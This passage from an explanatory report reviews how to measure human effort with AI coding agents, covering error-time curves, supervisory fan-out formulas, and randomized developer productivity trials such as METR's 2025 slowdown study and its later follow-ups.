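The predictions reproduced people's rankings of the tools less well. They agreed well with rankings of six tools on two collections of text (correlations of −0.96 and −0.71, negative because better tools should leave less to correct). With the other rankings, the correlation was weak or had the wrong sign. People may prefer a thoroughly rewritten sentence even if it differs greatly from the reference text that the model uses to count edits.

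Deciding which recorded times to keep requires judgement. Vadehra and colleagues discarded the 334 corrections that took more than 250 seconds, about 2% of the total. A correction may take a long time because the sentence is difficult or because the person took a phone call, so any cut-off risks removing real work along with the distractions.

### Inferring effort from errors

In 2015, researchers at Stanford University proposed a measure that doesn't depend on how long people choose to spend. They gave online workers small tasks under various time limits and recorded how often the answers were wrong. Almost everyone fails when the limit is very short, and errors become rarer as it gets longer. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve *e*(*t*) to the error rates, rescaled it to run from 1 down to 0, and used the area under it as their measure of effort:

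error-time area = ∫₀^∞ *e*(*t*) d*t*.

If *e*(*t*) is the share of people who cannot do the task in *t* seconds, the area under *e*(*t*) is the average time people need, so this area can measure effort. For example, if everyone fails with less than five seconds and succeeds with more, the area is five seconds.

The same curve shows how much time is enough for a good result. Workers with no time limit took 10.9 seconds to find a spelling error in a sentence, but 5.5 seconds were enough to bring the error rate down to 10%. Across ten types of task, the area under the curve matched the workers' own ranking of difficulty better than either the time they took or NASA-TLX, which separated the easy tasks poorly.

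The basic method requires short tasks with known answers, although the researchers also developed a version that uses agreement between workers instead. The method can also mislead when a task is so hard that extra time hardly helps, because the area is then small. To apply it to the review of an agent's work, a study could plant known errors and give reviewers two, five or ten minutes to find them. The resulting curve would provide the miss rates needed to calculate the total.

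### Interruptions, lapses and fatigue

The time that interruptions take is hard to measure. Robotics researchers faced this problem well before coding agents existed, because people who control robots remotely also have to divide their attention. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood split the time a person spends on a robot into four parts: checking which robot needs attention, recalling its situation and goals, working out what to do, and giving the command. Only the last part leaves keystrokes, and in their experience it was a minor one when people controlled several robots. The rest happens mostly in the person's head, so Olsen and Wood concluded that they couldn't time the interaction directly.

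A study could estimate how long people need to resume an interrupted task by measuring the time from the end of the interruption to their first action on that task. This estimate is a lower limit, because people may start typing before they fully remember what they were doing.

Another way to measure attention is to give people a second task, such as mental arithmetic, while they supervise a robot, and measure how much of it they complete. Olsen and Goodrich propose this in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* and describe an experiment by Crandall in which people completed far more arithmetic when the robot had more autonomy. The same test would show how much attention people give a web agent such as CowPilot between interventions.

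Lapses of attention are hard to record when people watch a system for a long time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied people in charge of several unmanned aircraft. Operators can lose track of what is going on when they have too much to do, or when they have too little and become bored and complacent. They may then take anywhere from seconds to minutes to notice that an aircraft needs help. A screen recording can look the same whether the person is alert or daydreaming. Researchers need an event with a known start time to measure the lapse, so that they can record how long the person takes to react.

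Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Scheduling every minute of an operator's time is therefore likely to lower the quality of supervision.

People tire over the course of a day, so a minute of attention late in the day is not equivalent to one earlier. Qiao and colleagues note that fatigue may have influenced behaviour even in their sessions of about two hours. If every participant uses the autonomous system in the morning and the mixed-initiative one in the afternoon, tiredness will make the mixed-initiative system look worse. Varying the order removes this bias, and recording missed errors by time of day would show how much tiredness matters.

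### How many agents can one person run?

While an agent works unattended, its user can start another. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses two quantities to calculate how many robots one person can manage. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can be ignored, on average, before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person must then attend to it to restore its performance.

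For a coding agent, neglect time ends when the work stops being useful, even if the agent is still running. If the agent in the billing example started altering the refunds ten minutes into its forty-minute run, its neglect time was ten minutes.

Each agent goes through a cycle of NT + IT minutes and needs the person for IT of them. *N* identical agents therefore need *N* · IT minutes of attention per cycle, and the person has NT + IT minutes to give. The largest possible *N* is the fan-out:

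fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

If each agent can work alone for 12 minutes after 3 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. The person attends to the first agent from minute 0 to minute 3, the second from minute 3 to minute 6, and so on until the fifth agent's turn ends at minute 15. By then the first agent has worked alone for 12 minutes and needs attention again.

If each agent stops while the person attends to it, only four of the five are working at any moment. Olsen and Wood count only the working robots, so they divide the time a robot is active, rather than its neglect time, by the interaction time. Their formula gives 12/3 = 4 for agents that stop during the interaction and 15/3 = 5 for agents that keep working.

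In their experiments, people searched simulated mazes with up to 18 robots. The average number of active robots was 1.46 for a type that stopped at every obstacle and 5.11 for a type that planned a route around obstacles. With fewer obstacles, the averages rose to 1.84 and 9.09. Fan-out thus depends on the task's difficulty as well as the robot, so a figure measured on easy tasks would be too high for hard ones.

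Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user, by letting a robot run until it got stuck. The results were too high, because users saw trouble coming and stepped in early, or set short goals when they didn't trust the robot with long ones. The time a coding agent can run in a benchmark may likewise overstate how long its user will leave it alone.

Longer runs don't always increase fan-out either. Olsen and Goodrich note that working alone for longer may require instructions so elaborate that the gain disappears. If increasing a robot's neglect time from 12 to 24 minutes raises its interaction time from 3 to 8 minutes, fan-out falls from 5 to 4.

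### What switching and waiting do to the figure

The five-agent schedule leaves the person no spare time and assumes instant switching between agents. If recalling what each agent was doing takes one minute, the interaction time becomes 4 minutes and the fan-out drops to 12/4 + 1 = 4. Recall can take longer when there are more agents. When Olsen and Wood made one type of robot faster, people could keep fewer of them busy. The average number of active robots fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and Olsen and Wood's measure of effort per interaction fell from 3.51 to 2.53.

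Agents also don't need help at neatly spaced times. When two stop together, one has to wait, and an agent may wait longer still if the person hasn't noticed that it stopped. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If agents wait two minutes on average, the fan-out in the example falls again, to 12 / (4 + 2) + 1 = 3.

In Cummings and Mitchell's flight simulation, including waiting times lowered the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%. Most of the waiting occurred because operators hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed them. Even with highly automated aircraft that needed attention only in exceptional cases, these failures to notice lowered the predicted number by 36%. Clear notifications might shorten such waits, but each one would also interrupt the operator.

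The simple formula also requires the agents to be alike and independent. For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to all the others. An agent that can work alone for only 4 minutes fails this check if two others need 3 minutes of attention each, because the person would return to it after 6. Agents that edit the same files aren't independent, because one agent's change can create work for another.

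### When sessions overlap

When one person runs several agents, it is also easy to count the same minutes twice. If one session lasts from 9:00 to 10:00 and another from 9:30 to 10:30, adding their lengths gives 120 minutes, although only 90 minutes passed and the person may have worked for fewer.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) avoids double-counting time across overlapping sessions by dividing the day into ten-minute windows. A window counts as working time if the person typed at least one message in it, and it counts only once however many sessions were open. Suppose the person typed in the first session at 9:02, 9:34 and 9:55, and in the second at 9:31, 9:58 and 10:24. Counting each session separately would give three windows each, or 60 minutes in total. Two of the windows are shared, so this rule counts four windows, or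 40 minutes. The difference matters in practice because one of the seven staff members in the study averaged at least 2.3 main agents at a time.

The rule doesn't count silent reading, so if the person studied a proposed change from 10:00 to 10:20 without typing, the total omits those twenty minutes. It can also overcount, since a one-word reply adds ten minutes. The two errors need not cancel out. The undercount is likely to be larger for an autonomous agent, whose user types little and may review a great deal at the end. A comparison based on typed messages could therefore favour the autonomous system.

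METR needed only a daily total for each person. To compare two systems on a single task, researchers would also have to divide each shared window between the sessions, for instance in proportion to the messages in each. Screen recordings from a few of the same days would show how much reading the windows leave out for each system.

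## What did timed experiments with software developers find?

Since 2022, several research groups have run randomized trials measuring software developers' time or output with and without AI. Developers with AI needed 56% less time in the earliest trial described here, but 19% more in METR's trial of early 2025. The two trials differed in the developers, the code, and the point at which timing stopped.

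The main trials compare people working alone with people working with AI. None of them tests AI working alone, so they don't show how an autonomous system compares with a mixed-initiative one. They do measure how much human time a task takes with an AI tool, but the result depends heavily on which work the researchers counted.

### The early trials, 2022 to 2024

GitHub Copilot began as a tool that suggests code while a developer types. In May and June 2022, just before its general release, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested it on 95 freelance programmers hired through the online marketplace Upwork (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Each programmer had to write a small web server in JavaScript. The researchers measured the time from when a participant received the starting files to when the code first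 passed all twelve tests, which participants could read in advance. Participants were paid between $20 and $160, with more for finishing faster.

Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8% with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%. These averages leave out the 25 people who didn't finish, whose abandoned attempts also took time. Peng and colleagues checked the quality of the code only with the twelve tests, and no one had to maintain the server afterwards.

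In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) set a task closer to ordinary company work. In June and July 2024, 96 Google engineers added a service that records messages from an invented product, starting from ten unfamiliar files with 474 lines of code. They had to search Google's codebase, edit several kinds of file and make all the tests pass. Half could use three AI features, which completed code, adjusted pasted code to its new surroundings, and wrote code from a description. The researchers timed activity in the code editor and related tools.

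Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, about 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. The published estimate of 21% less time comes from a statistical model that also accounts for seniority, daily coding hours and use of AI tools. That estimate is not statistically significant, because its confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more. A simpler comparison of the two groups, using the logarithm of the times, was significant (*p* = 0.038). The evidence for a gain is therefore weaker than the 21% figure alone suggests.

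Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers doing their normal jobs. Three companies gave their developers access to Copilot at randomly chosen times, and the researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week.

| Company | Developers enrolled | Difference in access | Change in weekly pull requests (standard error) |
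|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | About half had access for eight months while the rest did not | +27.4% (12.9) |
| Accenture | 320 | 61% had access for five months while the rest did not | +17.9% (18.7) |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | Everyone gained access, some teams six weeks before others | +54.0% (42.6) |
| Combined | 4,867 after exclusions | | +26.1% (10.3) |

A standard error indicates how far chance is likely to move an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. For the combined result, that interval runs from about 6% to 46% more pull requests. Of the separate results, only Microsoft's is statistically significant.

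The estimates are noisy mainly because developers complete no pull requests in most weeks and many of those offered Copilot didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the group with access signed up in the first two weeks. To estimate the effect on people who did use the tool, Cui and colleagues essentially divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in their rates of use, which enlarges random error along with the effect. For example, if the group with access produced 10% more and its rate of use was 40 percentage points higher, the estimated effect on users would be 10% / 0.4 = 25%.

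Another method compares developers' output before and after they started using Copilot, relative to colleagues' output in the same weeks. It gave an increase of only 6.2%. Cui and colleagues consider it less credible because developers choose when to start, and may do so based on how busy they are. They also describe a second experiment at Accenture, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. The estimated effect was 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this experiment would lower the combined increase to 21.3%.

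A count of pull requests doesn't measure the hours people worked. At Microsoft, the researchers found no signs that reviewers were getting worse code. The share of reviewers who approved a change rose by about 10%, and the number of comments and the time until a change was merged didn't shift measurably. At Accenture, the share of successful compilation attempts fell by 17%. Developers there may have been accepting suggestions and compiling to see whether they worked, which would add checking and repair that a pull-request count leaves out.

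### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, timed METR's 16 participants on work they would have done anyway. All regularly contributed to open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. On average, participants had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it.

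Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Because the tasks were set before the coin flip, developers could not choose easier tasks or divide the work differently when they had AI. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between people could not explain the result. METR paid developers $150 an hour, regardless of speed.

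When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. When AI was not allowed, they could still use search engines and ordinary code completion. The trial therefore measured the effect of *being allowed* to use AI. Developers prompted no AI model in 16.4% of the 44 usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed.

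Developers submitted each finished change as a pull request, usually got a review from another contributor, and made the changes requested. They logged their own working time before and after that review, and the sum of the two was the trial's main outcome. The effect is

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1,

so a value of −0.5 would mean that tasks took half as long, and +0.5 that they took half as long again.

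The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. A direct comparison of the average times gives *S* = +34%, but chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Before the coin flips, developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the model

log *T* = *α* + *β* · AI + *δ* · log *F* + *ε*,

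where *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the forecast without AI, and *ε* is the remaining variation. The effect is then *S* = *e*^*β* − 1. The result was a slowdown of 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%, although the developers themselves believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. Three quarters of them were slower with AI.

Logged times can be wrong, particularly when the person keeping the log knows which condition applies. Becker and colleagues checked the developers' logs against the length of their screen recordings. On the tasks that had recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the logs, so biased logging is unlikely to explain it.

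Developers' work after review averaged 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 minutes without, a difference that chance could explain. About 12% of the tasks had not been reviewed when the trial ended, so the researchers filled in the average post-review time for the same condition. Even when they assumed an extra hour for all the missing cases in one condition and none in the other, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. The outcome included all of the developer's work on a task but excluded the reviewers' time, so it did not cover all human work.

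### Where the time went

METR's staff labelled 143 hours of recordings, 29% of the hours worked, in steps of about ten seconds. They then excluded recordings with technical faults, forbidden AI use or a length that differed greatly from the logged time. This left 84 hours from 74 tasks.

When allowed to use AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for the AI's output (about 4% of their time), and reviewed and cleaned up that output (about 9%). They were also idle somewhat more of the time.

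Even these small shares could change the trial's result. If they applied to all the tasks, leaving out waiting and reviewing would reduce the time with AI from 1.19 to 1.19 × 0.87 ≈ 1.04 times the time without it. Most of the measured slowdown would disappear, even before subtracting the time spent on prompts. A trial that timed only the writing of code could have found a speedup with the same tools, people and tasks.

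Subtracting the time developers spent waiting would still leave a slowdown of about 14%, so they were not free to do something else during most of the extra elapsed time.

### Which causes found support?

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found support for five, unclear or mixed evidence on ten, and evidence against six. The trial's 16 developers were too few to test so many explanations separately, and the researchers call this part of their work speculative.

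One supported cause of the slowdown is the developers' familiarity with the code. AI slowed them more on the kinds of tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. It could help a great deal on unfamiliar tasks. One developer who had never used a certain feature of the version-control system estimated that a task involving it would have taken three more hours without AI.

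The AI also lacked context that the developers had never written down. One developer knew that a particular line had to stay because of an old compatibility problem, but the model had no access to this information. Giving the AI such context takes time that an expert working alone doesn't need to spend.

The size and age of the projects added to the difficulty, as developers reported that the AI changed unrelated parts of large files. Its output was also often unusable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. They all said they had to modify the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and doing the work by hand.

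The fifth supported cause is overconfidence. Developers expected AI to help, so they may have kept using it even when it slowed them down, although they were free to stop.

It is unclear whether lack of practice contributed to the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the rest. The one developer initially recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience with it was roughly 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer corrected an earlier answer to more than 100 hours. Including that developer's tasks brings the estimated effect of AI on experienced users' speed to about zero.

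Developers may also have done more than the task required when they used AI. They wrote 47% more code for each hour a task was forecast to take when AI was allowed, but this difference could be due to chance, and more code isn't necessarily more useful work. Some may have accepted slower work because it felt easier. Their comments on this were mixed, though 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial. If AI did make the work less tiring, comparing minutes overstates how much effort developers spent when using it.

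The evidence suggests that the result was not due to outdated models, unfamiliar editors, abandoned tasks, rule-breaking or the choice of statistical method. Developers mostly used leading models of the time, and the researchers found forbidden AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings.

Becker and colleagues also mention early tests of agents working alone on some of the same projects. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution, but typically left out documentation, important tests or the required formatting. Someone would have had to add these before a project accepted the change, so whether the core code worked is a poor measure of the total human effort.

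### Faster work, weaker understanding

A developer who saves time on a first version may need more time later if they don't understand the code. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *(Im)Paired Programming* with 54 computer science students, who built a web game resembling tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two tools, both based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the files and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The study had no group without AI, partly because a ban on AI is hard to enforce.

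Students had up to 50 minutes for the game. An AI model scored the results against 15 criteria, after the researchers had checked its scoring against their own. Students with the agent met more of the criteria and finished sooner. They also wrote an average of 5.8 prompts, compared with 11.6 for students without it.

Next came twelve questions about each student's own code, which they answered without seeing the code apart from the snippets in the questions.

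| Question type | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What does this part do? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing between the two snippets would give 50%, so students with the agent barely recognised their own programs. They predicted the effect of a change as well as the others did, perhaps because those questions were easier or because they had learned how the game behaved by using it.

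Finally, all students had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent scored about 4 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from −16 to +24 points). In a further analysis, starting from a better program was associated with a gain of 18 points and weaker understanding with a loss of 20, so the two nearly cancelled out. These two estimates are less reliable than the main comparison, because the experiment randomized which tool students used but not how well they understood their code.

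Students' understanding also varied with how they used the agent. Those who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, while those who let the next prompt accept them automatically answered 62%. The file-by-file group also knew more about web programming beforehand. If review does improve understanding, some of the time it takes helps with later work, and a study that stops at the first finished version will include that time but miss the benefit.

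### Why do the results conflict?

The trials differ in almost every feature that could affect the result.

| Study | Who took part | Who chose the task | Output fixed in advance? | Tool | Review and repair | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | Researchers | Yes, twelve tests | Copilot, 2022 | Repair until the tests passed, no review | 56% less time |
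| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers, new to the code | Researchers and engineers | Yes, tests | Google's internal tools, 2024 | Repair until the tests passed, no review | 21% less time, adjusted |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | Developers and employers, as part of normal work | No | Copilot, 2022–2023 | Hours not recorded | 26% more pull requests |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experts on their own projects | Developers, before the coin flip | Mostly, though some tasks left room for interpretation | Mainly Cursor with Claude, 2025 | Developer's time counted, reviewer's not | 19% more time |
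| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Researchers | Yes, 15 criteria | GPT-4.1 agent or limited chatbot | Only until submission | Better first version, sooner than with the chatbot |

Chance could explain some of the disagreement between the trials, but not all of it. The interval for the Google trial extends to 3% more time and METR's starts at 2% more, so the two just overlap. The interval for the web-server trial overlaps with Google's but is far from METR's. Weaker AI can't explain the slowdown either, because METR's participants had much better models than the freelancers of 2022.

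Familiarity with the code is a more promising explanation. Someone who has to look up how a web server formats its replies can save a lot of time with a tool that already has the answer. An expert in a project has less to look up and has to explain more to the tool. The pattern within METR's trial supports this explanation, as does the gain at Google, where the engineers were new to the code but worked within a large existing system. The Google result suggests that familiarity may matter more than the age of the codebase, although one imprecise result isn't enough to separate their effects.

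Years of experience are a poor measure of familiarity with the code. Copilot seemed to help less experienced developers more in the web-server trial and at Microsoft, while weak evidence from Google suggested larger gains for senior engineers. These results don't establish how much experts gain when working in unfamiliar code.

The company experiments are harder to explain this way. Their participants did their usual work, presumably often in code they knew, and still completed more pull requests. One possibility is that Copilot's short suggestions interrupted them less than writing prompts and reading long answers would have. Another is that the number of pull requests rose more than the amount of work done. If developers began to split one in every four changes into two, for instance, four changes would become five pull requests, a 25% increase with no extra output. Cui and colleagues argue,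 however, that company norms keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. Without records of hours and of the work in each pull request, it is uncertain how much output rose and how much human time that took.

A result could also reverse depending on when timing stops. Passing twelve visible tests is much easier than satisfying the maintainers of a mature project, who also expect documentation, further tests and a consistent style. In METR's trial, this higher standard had its effect mostly before submission, when developers read and cleaned up the AI's code. Time spent on work after review differed by only six minutes on average, too little to turn a substantial gain into a 19% slowdown.

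Pay also differed. The freelancers lost money with every half hour they took, whereas METR's participants earned the same hourly rate at any speed. Becker and colleagues expected hourly pay to have little effect on how people worked, and chose it partly because a bonus per task could have encouraged developers to split tasks or lower their standards. None of these trials varied the form of payment, so its effect is unknown.

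Literature reviews reach similar conclusions. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a review of 39 studies that found that the effect of AI depends strongly on the type of task, the developer's experience and their familiarity with the code. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture more specifically that AI saves time on new code, but that the gain shrinks or reverses on mature code. They note that none of the studies they reviewed was designed to test this.

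Experts on mature projects work on old code that they know well, so a test would have to separate the code's age from the developer's familiarity with it. Researchers could give developers tasks in new and old codebases, some familiar to them and some not, and randomly decide whether to allow AI on each task. They would also have to hold all work to the same acceptance standard and count the reviewers' time. If AI slowed only the people who knew the code, familiarity would be the better explanation. If it also slowed newcomers to old code, that would support the conjecture about mature code.

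METR's 19% slowdown does not describe current tools. Developers in that trial mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025, and Michels and colleagues report that no model has remained the usual choice for more than about six months since mid-2024. The way people work has changed too. Current agents read a whole codebase, change files, run the tests and continue until they finish or need help. Qiao and colleagues recorded developers spending about 19% of their sessions watching an agent work, whereas METR's participants spent about 4% of their time waiting for output. The two studies labelled activities differently, but the contrast suggests that METR's 2025 breakdown of developers' time is also out of date. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR dates the slowdown data to February to June 2025 and judges that its follow-up experiment, begun in August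 2025 with newer tools, gives an unreliable signal of the current effect.

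## How can the effect be measured once people refuse to work without AI?

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment to find out whether newer tools had changed the 19% slowdown found in its first trial. It kept most of the design, including the coin flip that decided for each task whether developers could use AI. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and another 47 were new and came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or recently started (METR, 2026). They supplied data on more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories, each of which holds the code of one project.

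With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference. METR still thinks that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It thinks its new estimates are too low because the experiment missed many of the people and tasks that AI would help most.

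### The tasks that never entered the experiment

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. In METR's later trial, more developers declined to join than in the first, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial, so doing such an issue by hand would have earned this developer $1,000 instead of $100. METR believes the lower rate also kept people and tasks out, but that developers' rising expectations of AI mattered more.

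An invented example shows why this lowers the estimate. A developer has ten tasks. Six are ordinary and take 100 minutes each by hand or 90 with AI. The other four suit AI well and take 300 minutes each by hand or 60 with AI.

| Tasks the developer submits | Minutes by hand | Minutes with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1,800 | 780 | 57% |
| Six ordinary, two suited to AI | 1,200 | 660 | 45% |
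| Six ordinary | 600 | 540 | 10% |

The coin flip is fair in every row, but it only balances the tasks the developer submits. A developer who submits only the ordinary tasks and logs every minute honestly will produce an estimated saving of 10% for a job where AI saves 57%.

How far this could move METR's figures depends on how many tasks are missing and how much AI helps with them. On the logarithmic scale that METR used in its first trial, the effect on all tasks is a weighted average,

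log *R* = (1 − *m*) · log *R*ₛ + *m* · log *R*ₕ,

where *R* is the time with AI divided by the time without it, *R*ₛ is the same ratio for submitted tasks, *R*ₕ the ratio for those held back, and *m* the share held back. For the new developers, *R*ₛ is 0.96. If they held back a fifth of their tasks and AI halves the time those take, the saving on all tasks is 16% rather than 4%. If AI cuts the time for those tasks to a fifth, it is 30%. Nobody knows *m*, because the survey asked developers whether they held tasks back, which is different from counting the tasks. METR thinks only a minority of tasks were affected.

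In a published reanalysis of the data METR released, AI reduced the time spent on the remaining tasks by about 6% overall. The reduction was 12% for tasks on which developers had forecast, before the coin flip, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The largest estimate for any one developer was 25%. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and AI helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%. These assumptions are deliberately generous to AI. The reanalysis gives no margins of error, so the gap between 12% and 5% could be due to chance. If the gap is real, developers can partly foresee where AI will help, and their choices about which tasks to hold back would bias the estimate in a way that random omissions would not.

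### Unfinished tasks and lost practice

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. This undermines the randomization, because the finished tasks in the two conditions no longer differ only by chance. If developers mostly abandoned the longest tasks, the ones they finished make work without AI look quicker than it is, which again hides some of AI's benefit. METR considers this a smaller problem than the tasks developers held back. METR also heard that code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation, could differ between the conditions, so some of the times being compared are for unequal work. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran had trouble logging their time.

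Loss of practice would push the estimate the other way. *cyborg evals*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that engineers used to AI are now slower without it than engineers were before. The essay imagines a task that took eight hours in 2024 and now takes 20 hours without AI. These hypothetical figures show how much the choice of baseline can matter. If the same task takes five hours with AI, the speed-up is fourfold compared with an unaided engineer today but only 1.6-fold compared with one in 2024. An employer deciding whether to withdraw AI needs the first figure, while an economist asking how much AI has added since 2024 needs the second. No new trial with today's engineers can measure the second. Developers who have never used AI would be a cleaner baseline, but they are scarce and, as the essay points out, unlike the typical professional.

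*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong essay, therefore considers reusing task completion times that researchers recorded before AI tools were common, so that no one has to work without AI. But the old tasks increasingly differ from the work people do now, and AI can complete many of them alone, so they are of little use for measuring what a person adds.

### What the alternative designs give up

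METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, in the hope that more participants would accept whichever condition they are assigned. A day without AI is easier to accept than months of doing half of one's tasks without it. But a short trial can include only short tasks, and it ends before anyone has to maintain the code. Higher pay also means less data for the same budget. At $50 an hour, $150,000 pays for 3,000 hours of work, but at $150 an hour it pays for only 1,000.

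Another option is to give everyone the same fixed task, so that nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI. The result then depends heavily on which task the researchers choose. Participants also no longer work on their own code, and their familiarity with it seemed to matter a lot in METR's first trial. The two conditions need different people, because anyone who has solved a task once will be faster the second time.

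*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) applies this experimental design to editing app screens. Participants had to convert a screen to dark mode, add a "Help and Support" option to a menu, and create a pop-up panel for comments. The trial randomly assigned them either to have access to Figma Make, which changes designs in response to written requests, or to edit only by hand. Participants with access could still edit by hand at any point, so the trial measures the effect of access to AI, as METR's trials do. Such precise tasks are easy to time, but they leave out the work of deciding what the design should be.

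A trial can also randomize developers rather than tasks, so that each person uses AI for all their work or for none of it. This removes some of the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But it makes recruitment harder, because a developer who won't do half their work without AI is even less likely to agree to do all of it without AI. METR adds that such a trial is less able to detect an effect.

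The loss of precision can be large. Suppose chance divides 57 developers into groups of 28 and 29. Suppose also that their typical times per task vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale, which puts about two thirds of them within a factor of 1.8 of the average. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

0.6 × √(1/28 + 1/29) ≈ 0.16.

If the two groups turned out equally fast, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 27% less time with AI to 37% more. Giving each developer more tasks would not narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from differences between people. Randomizing tasks avoids most of this problem, since each developer then works under both conditions. Researchers could also reduce the uncertainty, for example by timing everyone on a few tasks beforehand.

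### Comparing one model with another

If nobody wants to work without AI, researchers can give everyone AI and vary the model, as both LessWrong essays recommend. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* puts the cost at roughly $10,000 per new model for 50 tasks that take a software engineer with AI an average of one hour each. Testing experts in specialised fields could cost ten times as much.

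METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud published on 30 November, combines this idea with a fixed task. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further on new data, run as fast as possible. Participants were randomly assigned to work with either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 of those hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8.

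This method holds quality fixed and avoids a weakness of tests with a simple pass mark. Participants can almost always make a script run a little faster, so they can keep improving their result until their time is up, and better tools can lead to better results.

The time ratio still depends on the point on the curve where it is measured. Improvements usually get harder to find as work goes on. Suppose people with the older model reduce a script's running time to 22 minutes after four hours of work and to 20 minutes after eight. If the newer model takes two more minutes off at each point, its users reach 20 minutes after four hours instead of eight, a twofold speed-up. After eight hours, their script takes 18 minutes, only 10% less than with the older model. Both the time ratio and the difference in final performance are worth reporting, because a small improvement in the result can correspond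 to a large saving in time.

One task is also a narrow basis for a general figure. When an agent speeds up a script, each attempt produces a running time that it can read and try to beat. Work that depends on a client's taste or a colleague's approval offers no such quick feedback, so the gain there could be very different. Because agents can run unattended, a 1.8-fold saving in active time also does not necessarily mean that the result arrives 1.8 times sooner.

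Comparing two AI models also doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. For example, a task might take people ten hours by hand, and they might finish it 1.8 times as fast with a newer model as with an older one. If the older model slows them down to 12 hours, the newer one takes them 6.7 hours, which is 1.5 times as fast as working by hand. If the older model takes them two hours, the newer one takes them 1.1, which is nine times as fast as by hand. A company can use the 1.8 figure to choose between two subscriptions, but not to work out how much human effort AI has saved.

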